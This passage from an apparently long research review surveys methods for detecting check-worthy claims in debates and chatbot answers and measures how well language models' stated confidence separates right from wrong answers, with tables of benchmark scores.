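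Adding the four preceding sentences of the debate to the prompt did not help either. GPT-4 Turbo's score on ClaimBuster fell from 0.93 to 0.87.

These scores are now out of date, and the ones for ClaimBuster made the models look better than they were even in 2024. Majer and Šnajder used the 1,032 sentences on which three experts had agreed. They also suspected that the GPT models had seen the public dataset in training, because Llama 3 8B performed about as well as they did on the other datasets but worse on this one.

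Two further methods address the narrower question of whether a claim is verifiable. AFaCTA, which Ni and colleagues published in 2024, uses self-consistency, questioning a model about the same sentence in three steps and treating agreement between the answers as a sign that the label is reliable. Ni and colleagues tested it on PoliClaim, a set of sentences from US governors' speeches that they had labelled for verifiability. Majer and Šnajder report that AFaCTA's accuracy was 86% with GPT-4 and 76% with GPT-3.5.

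ContextClaim, a system by Li and colleagues, gives a classifier background knowledge about the names in a sentence. It retrieves Wikipedia articles about them, has a language model summarise the articles, and passes the summary to the classifier along with the sentence. Li and colleagues compared classifiers with and without the summaries in 20 combinations of model, training method and dataset. Summaries by GPT-4o improved F1 in 14 combinations and accuracy in 13. The best version was 86.5% accurate on PoliClaim, about the same as AFaCTA, and 79.3% accurate on the 2022 tweets, compared with 76.1% for the competition's winner.

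On the tweets, the summaries cut Llama 3's missed claims from 23 to 7 but raised its false alarms from 71 to 86. One false alarm was "Alaska made history this year", which is too vague to check. The summary gave accurate facts about Alaska's geography, and Llama 3 apparently treated the claim as checkable because its subject was well documented. With summaries by a different model, false alarms from RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, fell from 63 to 48. RoBERTa had learned from labelled examples how much weight to give the summaries.

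### What newer models score

*Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (Amatya, V and Setty, 2026) compares large commercial models with small ones and with a start-up's production model, an encoder fine-tuned on about 84,000 examples. The work began at the start-up, which scans news, debates and social media for claims to pass to fact-checkers. Running a large model on every sentence costs too much.

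The prompt for the language models describes several levels of check-worthiness. Claims that have high stakes for society or contain statistics are at the top, and personal stories and greetings are near the bottom. The model rates its confidence that a statement is check-worthy from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a flag. The main test set was 2,740 ClaimBuster sentences from the 2016 debates. The coders had labelled 725 of them (26%) check-worthy.

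| Model | Share flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.685 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.631 |
| Production model (fine-tuned) | 9% | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3 4B (small) | 66% | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.517 |

Amatya and colleagues report the F1 scores for all four models and the other columns for Gemma. For the other three models, the shares, precision and recall are approximate values derived from the F1 scores on the two classes. Flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 0.42, so all of these scores are less impressive than they might look.

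The production model and Gemma have almost the same F1 but would be very different to work with. The production model flags about 260 sentences, nearly all of them check-worthy, but misses two-thirds of the check-worthy sentences. Gemma finds nine-tenths of them, but someone would have to read 1,800 sentences to benefit. All four models use a cut-off of 0.5, yet the share of sentences they flag ranges from 9% to 66%, so a score of 0.5 evidently means something different in each model.

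GPT-5.2's lower score isn't comparable with the 0.93 that GPT-4 Turbo reached two years earlier, because the newer test includes sentences on which coders disagreed and its prompt doesn't use ClaimBuster's definition. For instance, ClaimBuster's coders labelled "Iran now and Russia are now against us" check-worthy, but the prompt puts loosely phrased generalisations near the bottom of its scale, and Gemma gave the sentence 0.10. Some of the models' apparent errors probably came from following a prompt whose rules differed from the coders'.

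### Correcting the scores with labelled neighbours

Amatya and colleagues' remedy is to look at how the model scored similar sentences that people have already labelled. For each new sentence, the method finds the k most similar sentences in a labelled collection. It subtracts the model's score for each of these neighbours from its human label, which is 1 for check-worthy and 0 otherwise. It then adds the average difference to the new sentence's score:

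corrected score = model's score + average of (human label − model's score) over the k neighbours

The coders labelled the sentence "President Obama said you keep your doctor, you keep your plan" check-worthy, but Gemma 3 4B gave it a score of only 0.10. With three neighbours, the average difference between label and score was 0.70, which raised the sentence's score to 0.80, so it was flagged. An average that high is possible only if all three neighbours were labelled check-worthy. Gemma's average score for them must then have been 0.30, so it had underrated them too.

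The formula works because a constant bias cancels out. The corrected score is the share of neighbours that are check-worthy, plus the model's score for the new sentence minus its average score for the neighbours. If a model rates every sentence on a topic 0.3 too low, that difference stays the same.

The correction fails when a claim's neighbours are a poor guide to it. Gemma correctly flagged "But the Middle East still controls a lot of the prices" with a score of 0.70. None of its three neighbours was check-worthy, but Gemma had scored them at 0.73 on average, so the correction lowered the claim's score to −0.03 and removed the flag. Because corrected scores can fall below zero, they can be used to set a cut-off but not as the probability that a claim is check-worthy.

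The next table gives F1 on the check-worthy class before and after correction with ten neighbours. The corrected scores are approximate. The last row uses only the neighbours' labels, without the language model. The second test set, which Amatya and colleagues call CLEF 2024, has 317 sentences.

| Model | ClaimBuster | Corrected | CLEF 2024 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.70 | 0.731 | 0.79 |
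| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.631 | 0.72 | 0.761 | 0.84 |
| Production model | 0.505 | 0.63 | 0.547 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.517 | 0.57 | 0.655 | 0.74 |
| Neighbours' labels only | – | 0.54 | – | 0.74 |

The correction helps every model in the table, although GPT-5.2 gains little on ClaimBuster and does slightly worse than it did uncorrected if the method uses only three neighbours. As the last row shows, looking up ten labelled neighbours worked about as well as asking GPT-5.2 on the CLEF sentences, and Gemma added nothing to the neighbours' labels there. The large models did add a lot on the ClaimBuster sentences.

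The CLEF column is weaker evidence than it seems. Its English sentences also come from ClaimBuster's presidential debates, so it doesn't test another kind of text or another definition of check-worthiness. The class counts almost exactly match the competition's practice set rather than its final test, so the scores can't be compared with FactFinders' 0.80.

Amatya and colleagues also calculated a margin of error for each corrected score. Intervals that should have been right 95% of the time were right only 65% of the time on ClaimBuster with three neighbours, and 47% with ten. Using more neighbours narrows the intervals but brings in less similar sentences. They recommend treating the intervals as a rough guide to which scores are less certain.

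### A check-worthiness flag has a confidence problem of its own

A rule that marks every number treats all numbers as equally important, whereas a prompted flagger scores each claim by how confident the model is that it deserves checking. A confidence flag instead uses the model's confidence that the claim is true. Both scores come from the same kind of system and can be badly calibrated in the same way. On ClaimBuster, Gemma 3 4B gave check-worthy sentences an average score of 0.68 and the others 0.48, so a cut-off of 0.5 would flag many unimportant sentences.

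Majer and Šnajder were more optimistic, concluding that a model that classifies accurately can also rank claims reliably. They ranked claims by the probability that the model assigned to a positive answer. GPT-4 Turbo's average precision was 0.95 on ClaimBuster's expert-agreed sentences but only 0.55 on the COVID-19 tweets, and just two of Llama 3 8B's ten top-ranked tweets were check-worthy.

The two findings are compatible, because a ranking can be good even if every score is too low. A newsroom that works down a list until its time runs out needs only the ranking. A flagging layer that marks everything above 0.5 also needs the scores to be accurate. Self-consistency doesn't guarantee this, because repeated answers can agree on the wrong label, as Amatya and colleagues point out. Correcting the scores requires a sample that people have labelled using the flag's definition of check-worthy.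 Amatya and colleagues used 1,314 sentences for ClaimBuster and 2,406 for the CLEF set, and a product that flags claims in AI answers would need its own sample.

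## Check-worthiness in the answers of language models

A filter for check-worthy sentences saves a lot of work in a political debate, where about two-thirds of the sentences contain no factual claim. Answers from language models tend to contain more facts, so the filter removes less. Researchers can also use datasets built from such answers to test whether the claims that matter most are more likely to be false.

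### When almost every claim qualifies

Wang and colleagues built Factcheck-Bench in 2023 from 94 answers by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The answers contained 678 claims, and annotators judged 661 of them check-worthy. Of the other 17, 16 were opinions and one was not a claim. A program that flags everything would therefore be right about 97.5% of the claims, whereas ChatGPT was right about 93.2% when asked to sort them itself. Even a perfect filter would reduce the number of claims the reader has to check by only 17, or 2.5%.

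ChatGPT also tried to identify the 277 sentences, out of 311, that contained a factual statement. Its published scores imply that it would have dropped 68 sentences, about two-thirds of which (46) did contain a factual statement and should have been shown to the reader.

The 97.5% partly reflects how Wang and colleagues set up the benchmark. They looked for answers made up mostly of facts. They also assumed that users care about every factual claim, so "check-worthy" means little more than "verifiable". *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (2024) uses the word just as loosely. Its prompt tells the model to report that there are no check-worthy claims if a text contains no verifiable facts. Wang and colleagues graded importance separately, but dropping the lowest grade would have removed only 32 claims, or 5%.

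Of the 661 check-worthy claims, 159 (24%) were false. Wang and colleagues selected answers that were likely to contain errors, so this is not ChatGPT's normal error rate. Some were hallucinations that users had posted on Twitter. Others were answers to a public set of questions, included only if an automatic checker found support for less than a fifth of their claims. The check-worthy label covers every error, since opinions can't be false, but it also covers nearly every claim, so its lift is only 1.03.

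The annotators' searches were a better guide to which claims were false. The evidence a program retrieved was enough to reach a verdict on 439 of the check-worthy claims, and 19% of those were false. Annotators had to search by hand for the other 222, and 34% of those were false. Nearly half of all the errors were in this second group, so a flagging layer that passes a claim when a quick search finds no evidence against it would miss many of them.

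### Importance and error in JSFactCheckBench

A finer grading of importance might better separate true claims from false ones. For JSFactCheckBench, Niwa and colleagues collected 170 answers from eleven models to 85 questions about misleading information that had spread on Japanese social media. Professional annotators graded each of the 1,913 claims by its role in the answer. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, the claim that it is free is a main claim, the claim that the hospital may charge for treatment is supplementary, and a claim about the colour of Japanese fire engines is irrelevant. The annotators also used web pages from approved sites to judge whether each claim was true.

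| Role in the answer | Claims | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Refuted, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 483 | 250 | 70 | 140 | 21.9% |
| Supplementary | 1,250 | 625 | 172 | 345 | 21.6% |
| Irrelevant | 180 | 54 | 8 | 74 | 12.9% |

The totals include 175 claims that nobody could evaluate, such as value judgements. Among the claims annotators could decide, 21.9% of main claims and 21.6% of supplementary claims were wrong, so importance hardly predicted error. Flagging only the main claims would mark 27% of the decided claims and catch 28% of the errors, a lift of 1.03.

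The sample is too small to rule out a gap of about five percentage points in either direction. The questions came from online misinformation, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. This is still the most direct evidence on the point. Wang and colleagues graded both importance and truth but did not report error rates by importance.

Verifying a claim cost about $7.50, which paid three annotators to spend about three minutes each on pages that a program had already found. An average answer has 11 claims, so checking all of them this way costs about $84, compared with $21 for the main claims alone. The project spent about $52 on checking main claims for each one the annotators refuted, and about $55 for each refuted supplementary claim. By the earlier cost rule, this kind of check is worth paying for if relying on a false claim would cost the user more than about $50 to $55. Many errors in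 casual answers cost less, but a wrong answer about a tax exemption, one of the topics in the dataset, could easily cost more.

Checking claims with a program costs much less, but the program may be least accurate on the most important claims. Niwa and colleagues gave six newer models each claim and the page the annotators had relied on. All six judged main claims less accurately than supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, although the gap was statistically significant for only three. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 75%, but was right on only 67% of main claims, compared with 71% for GPT-5.1. The mix of true and false claims was nearly the same in both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap.

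A checker's verdict can also depend on how much of the answer it is given. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full answer to the prompt, all four small open models became much more likely to call a claim supported. One of them, LLM-jp-4, accepted 54% of claims when given the claim, the date and the relevant passage, but 93% when also given the question and full answer, despite an instruction not to treat the answer as evidence. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed much less. A flagging layer that uses a small model as its checker should therefore rewrite each claim to make sense on its own and send it without the rest of the answer.

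### Extracting only what can be checked

Early programs for scoring the accuracy of long answers split the whole text into claims and tried to verify all of them. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives examples from one such program, SAFE. It extracted the claim "3.2 is a number" and split one sentence about a museum, Longwood House, into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Such claims waste checks and distort the score.

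Song and colleagues' program, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state and include the details needed to identify it, such as the time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" describes an event, and "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA" describes a state. The program processes one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before and one after for context, and skips advice, fiction and opinion. Three people compared its lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

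The number of verifiable claims in an answer depends heavily on what the user asks for. In answers by GPT-4, VeriScore found 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence in short stories, 0.92 in replies to prompts that ChatGPT users had shared online, 2.08 in biographies and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books. Flagging every verifiable claim would therefore mark almost nothing in a short story but an average of about two claims per sentence in a biography.

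A claim that is verifiable in principle can still be hard to verify in practice. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 extracted claims against up to ten Google results each. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 3%, but 42% remained undecided. Some claims were too vague, such as one about an unidentified systematic review of nicotine research. In other cases, the search results confirmed the parts of a claim but not the connection between them. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for long research reports written by AI agents, the verifier can directly assess at most 62.5% of the verifiable content. Having a language model predict where the evidence for the remaining claims lies raises this to about 91%.

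Metropolitansky and Larson compared six ways of finding verifiable content, including their own system, Claimify, all running on GPT-4o. Three people labelled 6,490 sentences from answers by Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. In the test sample, 63% of the sentences contained a factual claim. The shares of sentences flagged are approximate, calculated from the published precision and recall.

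| Method | Sentences flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 63% | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Factcheck-GPT (Wang and colleagues' prompt) | 77% | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| AFaCTA | 74% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| VeriScore | 43% | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| SAFE | 97% | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| DnD | 99% | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Flagging every sentence would give an F1 of 0.77, so SAFE and DnD, another program that splits text into claims, barely filter. Nearly everything VeriScore flags is verifiable, but it misses about a third of the sentences that contain a claim. Those misses matter more for protecting a reader, who would see the sentences unflagged, than for scoring a model. Claimify did best, but its developers ran the test and one of them helped label the sentences.

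Scoring extraction by the number of sentences found can miss lost details. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes". A program that extracts "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" has found the sentence but lost both numbers, the details most worth checking. When they scored each piece of information separately, Claimify's recall fell to 0.88 and VeriScore's to 0.56. Extraction can also add claims the model never made. About 11% of DnD's claims did not follow from the answer, compared with 1% for Claimify and VeriScore.

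Speed is another obstacle to running such a program on every answer. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) calculate that VeriScore needs about 60 calls to models and search engines for a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, which takes around 100 seconds. Their faster version searches for each sentence as written, then uses a small fine-tuned model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass. It is 6.6 times as fast, and its scores for whole answers correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. But only 66% of VeriScore's claims appeared in its output with the same verdict, while 18% had a different verdict and 15% were missing. These differences can partly cancel out in an answer's average score, but each one would change what a flagging layer shows the reader.

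### Check-worthiness in medical answers

MedFact uses a stricter definition than Factcheck-Bench and applies it to medical advice. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MEDFACT*, had a language model answer questions from a Chinese medical dataset, then had another model, DeepSeek-V2.5, decide which claims were check-worthy. Its prompt lists four factors:

- **Popularity:** whether people often share or debate the claim.
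- **Public interest:** whether people would want to know if it is true.
- **Impact:** whether checking it could change what people decide, do or believe.
- **Timeliness:** whether it relates to current events.

People then reviewed and corrected the model's choices. In one answer to a patient with gastritis, the filter kept the claim that drugs such as omeprazole reduce stomach acid and dropped the claim that a hot water bottle can relieve stomach pain.

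Impact is a sensible criterion for a patient, but the other three suit a newsroom better. The paper that Chen and colleagues cite for these criteria is a study of Google searches about COVID-19. A person with a rare disease needs correct information even if nobody is debating it online. Widely discussed medical claims may also be more reliable than obscure ones. If so, choosing claims by popularity would direct checks away from errors. This can't be tested with MedFact because Chen and colleagues did not check the claims they dropped.

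The evidence refuted only 1% of the 7,409 remaining claims. One refuted claim was that sex is usually not restricted during recovery from an abortion, although the evidence included advice to wait at least a month. Another 21% were only partly supported, often because the evidence covered only part of the claim. The next table shows how much the share of false claims varies between datasets. The percentages for Niwa and colleagues exclude claims that nobody could evaluate.

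| Dataset | Questions or answers | Claims | False | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Answers likely to contain errors | 661 | 24% | 5% |
| Niwa and colleagues | Questions about online misinformation | 1,738 | 14% | 32% |
| Song and colleagues | Eight kinds of prompt | 320 | 3% | 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | Medical questions | 7,409 | 1% | 12% |

These figures can't be used to rank the models or the definitions of check-worthiness, because the datasets differ in how their makers chose the questions, how hard they looked for evidence and what they counted as false. Wang and colleagues' annotators searched by hand when the retrieved evidence was not enough, while Song and colleagues' annotators used only the search results they were given. Some of the undecided claims are probably false. To know how precise its flags will be, a product team needs an error rate measured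 on answers to its own users' questions.

### Whether a flag built for debates transfers

No published study appears to have run a classifier trained on ClaimBuster or CheckThat! labels over language models' answers and compared its flags with human judgements. Amatya and colleagues' production classifier, for example, was up to date in 2026, but they tested it only on debate sentences. This gap matters because the published tests on chatbot answers use prompted models, and *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) reports that fine-tuned classifiers consistently beat prompted models in the CheckThat! competitions.

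*WildClaims* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test. The team took 3,000 real ChatGPT conversations, excluding mathematics and coding, and extracted 31,108 claims with a simple prompt and 90,797 with VeriScore's method. GPT-4.1 then judged whether each claim was check-worthy, using two prompts, one based on ClaimBuster's original instructions to its coders and one based on Majer and Šnajder's prompts. For comparison, team members labelled 100 claims from each extraction method by whether they needed checking against an outside source. They judged 40% of the simple prompt's claims and 64% of VeriScore's to be check-worthy.

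| Claims extracted by | Check-worthiness prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of flagging every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | ClaimBuster | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Simple prompt | Majer and Šnajder | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| VeriScore | ClaimBuster | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| VeriScore | Majer and Šnajder | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The last column is calculated from the share of claims that people judged check-worthy. ClaimBuster's criterion works fairly well on the simple prompt's claims, but on VeriScore's claims it is only slightly better than flagging everything. On VeriScore's claims, Majer and Šnajder's prompt does worse than flagging everything because it misses half of the check-worthy claims. Prompts of this kind had reached an F1 of 0.93 on debate sentences that experts agreed about.

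The two main annotators also disagreed about what needed checking. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for the simple prompt's claims and 0.58 for VeriScore's. Each sample had only 100 claims, so small differences between the prompts mean little.

Across all the conversations, ClaimBuster's criterion flagged 69% of the simple prompt's claims and 91% of VeriScore's. The lower figure is close to the rate in debates, where ClaimBuster's coders judged about 70% of factual sentences check-worthy. But about two-thirds of debate sentences contain no factual claim, compared with 37% of sentences in the Copilot answers and 11% in Factcheck-Bench. Most of the filter's value in a debate therefore comes from removing sentences with no factual claims. In a chatbot's answer, a claim extractor has already removed these before the check-worthiness prompt is applied.

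An average reply of 219 words had 11 check-worthy claims, or one every 20 words, when ClaimBuster's criterion was applied to VeriScore's claims. Many were in replies to people who had not asked for information. For example, one user asked for a fake lawsuit over a punch in a park in Ontario, and the reply cited a law that does not exist. Joko and colleagues found at least one check-worthy claim in 58% of creative-writing replies. VeriScore found almost no verifiable claims per sentence in short stories, but the two results are compatible because a single claim in a long story is enough for the whole reply to count.

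AFaCTA was designed for political speech, so its accuracy on AI answers is another partial test of transfer. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, it was 82% accurate on Copilot answers, against 86% on governors' speeches. Flagging every Copilot sentence would have been 63% accurate. The four-point drop means little because the models and labels differed, but a prompt for spotting verifiable sentences can evidently work on AI answers too. Judging which of those sentences matter seems harder to transfer.

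A trained classifier might do worse than these prompts because it learns from the particular sentences in its training data. ClaimBuster's coders labelled "I have no loans from Russia" check-worthy and "I was in the Senate before I became secretary of state" not check-worthy. Neither resembles a chatbot's explanation of a drug interaction. A few hundred labelled claims from real answers would be enough for a first test, and labelling them would take much less work than checking whether each one is true.

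### Public interest or harm to the user

One response to these results is that public interest is the wrong criterion for a chatbot. A newsroom chooses claims on behalf of its readers, but a chatbot's answer usually has one reader with a particular decision to make. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *VEX-Bench* that earlier research has not agreed on a definition of check-worthiness, because priorities depend on an organisation's goals and resources. By that reasoning, a definition for chatbots should start from what the user stands to lose if a claim is wrong.

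There is a good argument against using newsroom prompts unchanged on AI answers. The prompt that Amatya and colleagues used puts "logistics" in the second-lowest category, alongside greetings and nostalgia. That suits a fact-checking desk, but a visa application deadline is also logistics, and it may be the only claim in an answer that the user must get right.

Replacing public interest with importance to the question is a smaller improvement than it seems. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which measures whether answers include the key facts, scores the importance of each fact as

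importance = α × relevance + β × salience

A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, which is how much it helps to answer the question, and for salience, which is how central it is to the topic. The method rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and weights them by α and β. Neither rating measures harm. In the ambulance example, the main claim is that the call is free, but a visitor without insurance could lose far more money by misunderstanding the supplementary claim about hospital charges.

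Another measure of importance could make a flagging layer miss some hallucinations. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives a fact more weight the more of them mention it. This is reasonable for grading whether an answer covers the essentials. But other models are unlikely to mention *Harrow v. Lindqvist Estates*, the court case that one model made up, so it would get little or no weight. A false belief that the models share would still get a high weight.

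Harm to the user is the better criterion in principle, since it is the H in the rule for when a check is worth making, but the software rarely has the information to judge it. Readers might use the same paragraph about deposits to settle a bet or a lawsuit. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) shows that standard accuracy scores often don't reflect errors in key information, but it leaves open how to weight claims. It suggests that the weights would have to follow users' preferences and might vary with the type of question or topic.

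Even a perfect measure of the harm each claim would do if false would only help decide which claims to check first. In JSFactCheckBench, checking main claims first would find about as many errors per dollar as checking supplementary ones first. Checking main claims first would still be better if errors in the direct answer do more harm, as they often will. But finding more errors with the same number of checks requires a separate signal of which claims are likely to be false.

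## How accurate models' self-reported confidence is

The easiest way to look for claims that may be false is to ask the model how sure it is. This takes one extra line in the prompt and works in an ordinary chat window. In tests published in 2026, some models' stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while other models' low-confidence answers contained most of their errors.

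### Ways to ask

In most studies, the model states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 along with its answer. In others, it picks a phrase on a scale from "no chance" to "almost certain", keeps or withdraws its answer, or rates each claim separately.

The format in which a model reports its confidence affects how accurate that confidence is. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to report confidence in several formats. On mathematics problems, the AUC was 0.74 with "low", "medium" and "high", 0.79 with a digit from 0 to 9, and 0.82 with a probability. The format can also make the answers themselves less accurate. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) had seven small models report confidence by choosing among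 ten phrases, and five of them got fewer than 5% of trivia questions right. When the prompt asked for a number instead, those five models scored between 59% and 76%.

Word probabilities and agreement between samples measure something different from stated confidence. A word probability partly reflects how predictable the phrasing is, so a claim that could be worded in many ways may get a low score even if the model's confidence in it is high. Agreement measures whether the model would give the same answer again, which it will also do when it is consistently wrong. A hybrid method is to ask the model whether its answer is true and measure the probability it assigns to the word "True". In the dialogues studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), this probability was generally higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the model, and barely changed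 when the user repeated the question or agreed.

These signals can give very different readings of the same text. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored the steps of models' written reasoning in several ways. On a set of very hard expert questions, the open model QwQ-32B got 11% right. Its average confidence was 61% by word probabilities, 70% by agreement, and 82% by a method that also used the model's internal states. A second model rated the wording of the steps as 55% decisive. These are averages over reasoning steps, so they needn't match the accuracy of the final answers. But with a 65% threshold, whether the same reasoning was flagged as doubtful would depend on the signal used.

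### Calibration without ranking, and the reverse

The model described earlier that always states 70% is calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to rank its answers. A model can also be poorly calibrated and still rank its answers well. Suppose a model answers ten questions, stating 99% confidence in the eight it gets right and 95% in the two it gets wrong. Its average confidence is about 18 points higher than its accuracy, yet flagging every answer below 97% would catch both errors without flagging any right answers.

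Such scores would be misleading if used to calculate whether a check is worthwhile, but they could be corrected. A score that is the same for every answer can't help anyone choose between answers, even after correction.

### An audit of answers from documents

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six companies' flagship models as financial analysts. Each model had tools to search a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. It answered 41 questions three times each and rated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 100. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the "clean" condition, and many irrelevant ones as well in the "buried" condition.

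In the clean condition, the self-reported confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 98.5%, but its accuracy was 83%. All 123 of its answers had a confidence of at least 90%, so flagging answers below 90% would have caught none of its 21 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, with an average confidence of about 92% and an accuracy of 89%. Flagging its answers below 90% would have marked 21% of them and caught 8 of its 13 errors, 2.9 times as many as expected from flagging the same number at random.

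The next table applies the same 90% threshold to the buried condition. The averages, shares and lifts are calculated from the published counts, which leave out 14 wrong answers that came without a number.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Right | Answers below 90% | Errors among them | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 79% | 4% | 4 of 26 | 3.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (Google) | 94% | 73% | 10% | 10 of 31 | 3.3 |
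| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 95% | 74% | 18% | 10 of 32 | 1.7 |
| Fable 5 | 88% | 81% | 31% | 14 of 23 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 89% | 81% | 30% | 16 of 23 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 85% | 74% | 38% | 27 of 32 | 2.2 |

All six models were overconfident, but their confidence was still useful for finding errors. Qwen3.8-Max overstated its accuracy by 11 points, yet its low-confidence answers contained 84% of its errors. GPT-5.6-sol gave only five answers a confidence below 90%. Four of them were wrong, which gave it the highest lift, but flagging only those five missed 22 other errors. GPT-5.6-sol also had to answer 25 questions after using up its search budget. It got only 11 of these right, although its confidence must have been 90% or higher on at least 20 of them.

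Some of the measured overconfidence comes from the grading. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where the answer key had "$8.4 million". A matcher that allowed for such differences accepted 46 of the roughly 280 answers marked wrong across both conditions, and Sánchez found two defective questions. Under the original grading, 72% of wrong answers in the buried condition had a confidence of 80% or more. Under a provisional regrading, this fell to about 50%.

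### The same model on other tasks

GPT-5.6-sol looked much better calibrated when judging whether face portraits were real or made by AI. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 19 models 198 portraits one at a time and asked for a verdict and a confidence level on each. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Its confidence was also close to its accuracy on an easy chart-reading quiz that Sánchez gave to models.

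| Task | GPT-5.6-sol: stated | Right | Fable 5: stated | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 93% | 93% | 83% | 89% |
| Charts | 98% | 97% | 89% | 97% |
| Documents, clean | 98% | 83% | 92% | 89% |
| Documents, buried | 98% | 79% | 88% | 81% |

GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was nearly the same on charts and documents, although it made far more errors on the documents. It was calibrated on the charts because they were easy enough for its accuracy to match its 98% confidence. Fable 5 was underconfident on the two visual tasks and overconfident on the documents. It was also more confident about the clean documents than about the charts, even though it got more of the charts right, so its good calibration on the clean documents may be partly luck. The portrait result is also less secure than the 0.1-point gap suggests, because GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy dropped to 84.5% in one of five repeats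 with different practice images.

A product team can't assume that a model calibrated on one kind of question will be calibrated on another. Even a model's ability to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones may not carry over. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) compared 20 models on two tests, one that asked them to keep or withdraw their answers and one that asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models' AUCs, which measure this ability, had zero correlation between the two tests. The tests differed in both questions and format, so either could have contributed to the result.

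A model's confidence can still help rank very hard problems by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its estimates predicted its successes with an AUC of 0.71, even though nobody knew the answers when it made the estimates.

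### Where the claim about seven models comes from

Some of the strongest evidence against self-reported confidence comes from small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) says in its introduction that stated confidence failed a validity test in "seven frontier models". But the seven-model test published in April 2026, the one that tried the ten phrases, used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer.

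Those models answered 524 trivia questions. On average, they reported at least 95% confidence in 92% of their answers, and two of the models never went below 50%. All seven failed the test, which requires a model to report confidence below 50% for a meaningful share of its errors. Their AUCs were between 0.53 and 0.68, slightly better than chance, because the few lower scores tended to be for wrong answers. Cacioli limits the conclusion to small models and one plain prompt.

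Larger models did better on a related test. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026, corrected in November), 20 models answered 452 questions with two options each, then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Fifteen models passed by withdrawing wrong answers measurably more often than right ones. They withdrew between 10% and 60% of their wrong answers, so recall would have varied widely between models if withdrawals had been used as flags. Four models had unclear results, and only DeepSeek-R1 clearly failed, withdrawing 95% of its correct answers.

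When models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, most failed if "low" meant below 50%, but most passed if it meant below 90% or 95%. A flag set at a seemingly sensible threshold, such as 50% or 70%, may therefore mark almost nothing, even though the same model's scores would be useful at 90%.

The correction also shows how easily a test can give the wrong result for a model. The first version had counted 71 questions that DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer as confident errors, and reported that its confidence was inverted. The *Atlas* first listed GPT-oss-120B with an AUC of 0.53. The software had filled in a confidence of 50% for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers because it couldn't find a number in the reply. Without those values, the AUC was 0.80.

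### Signs that newer models are improving

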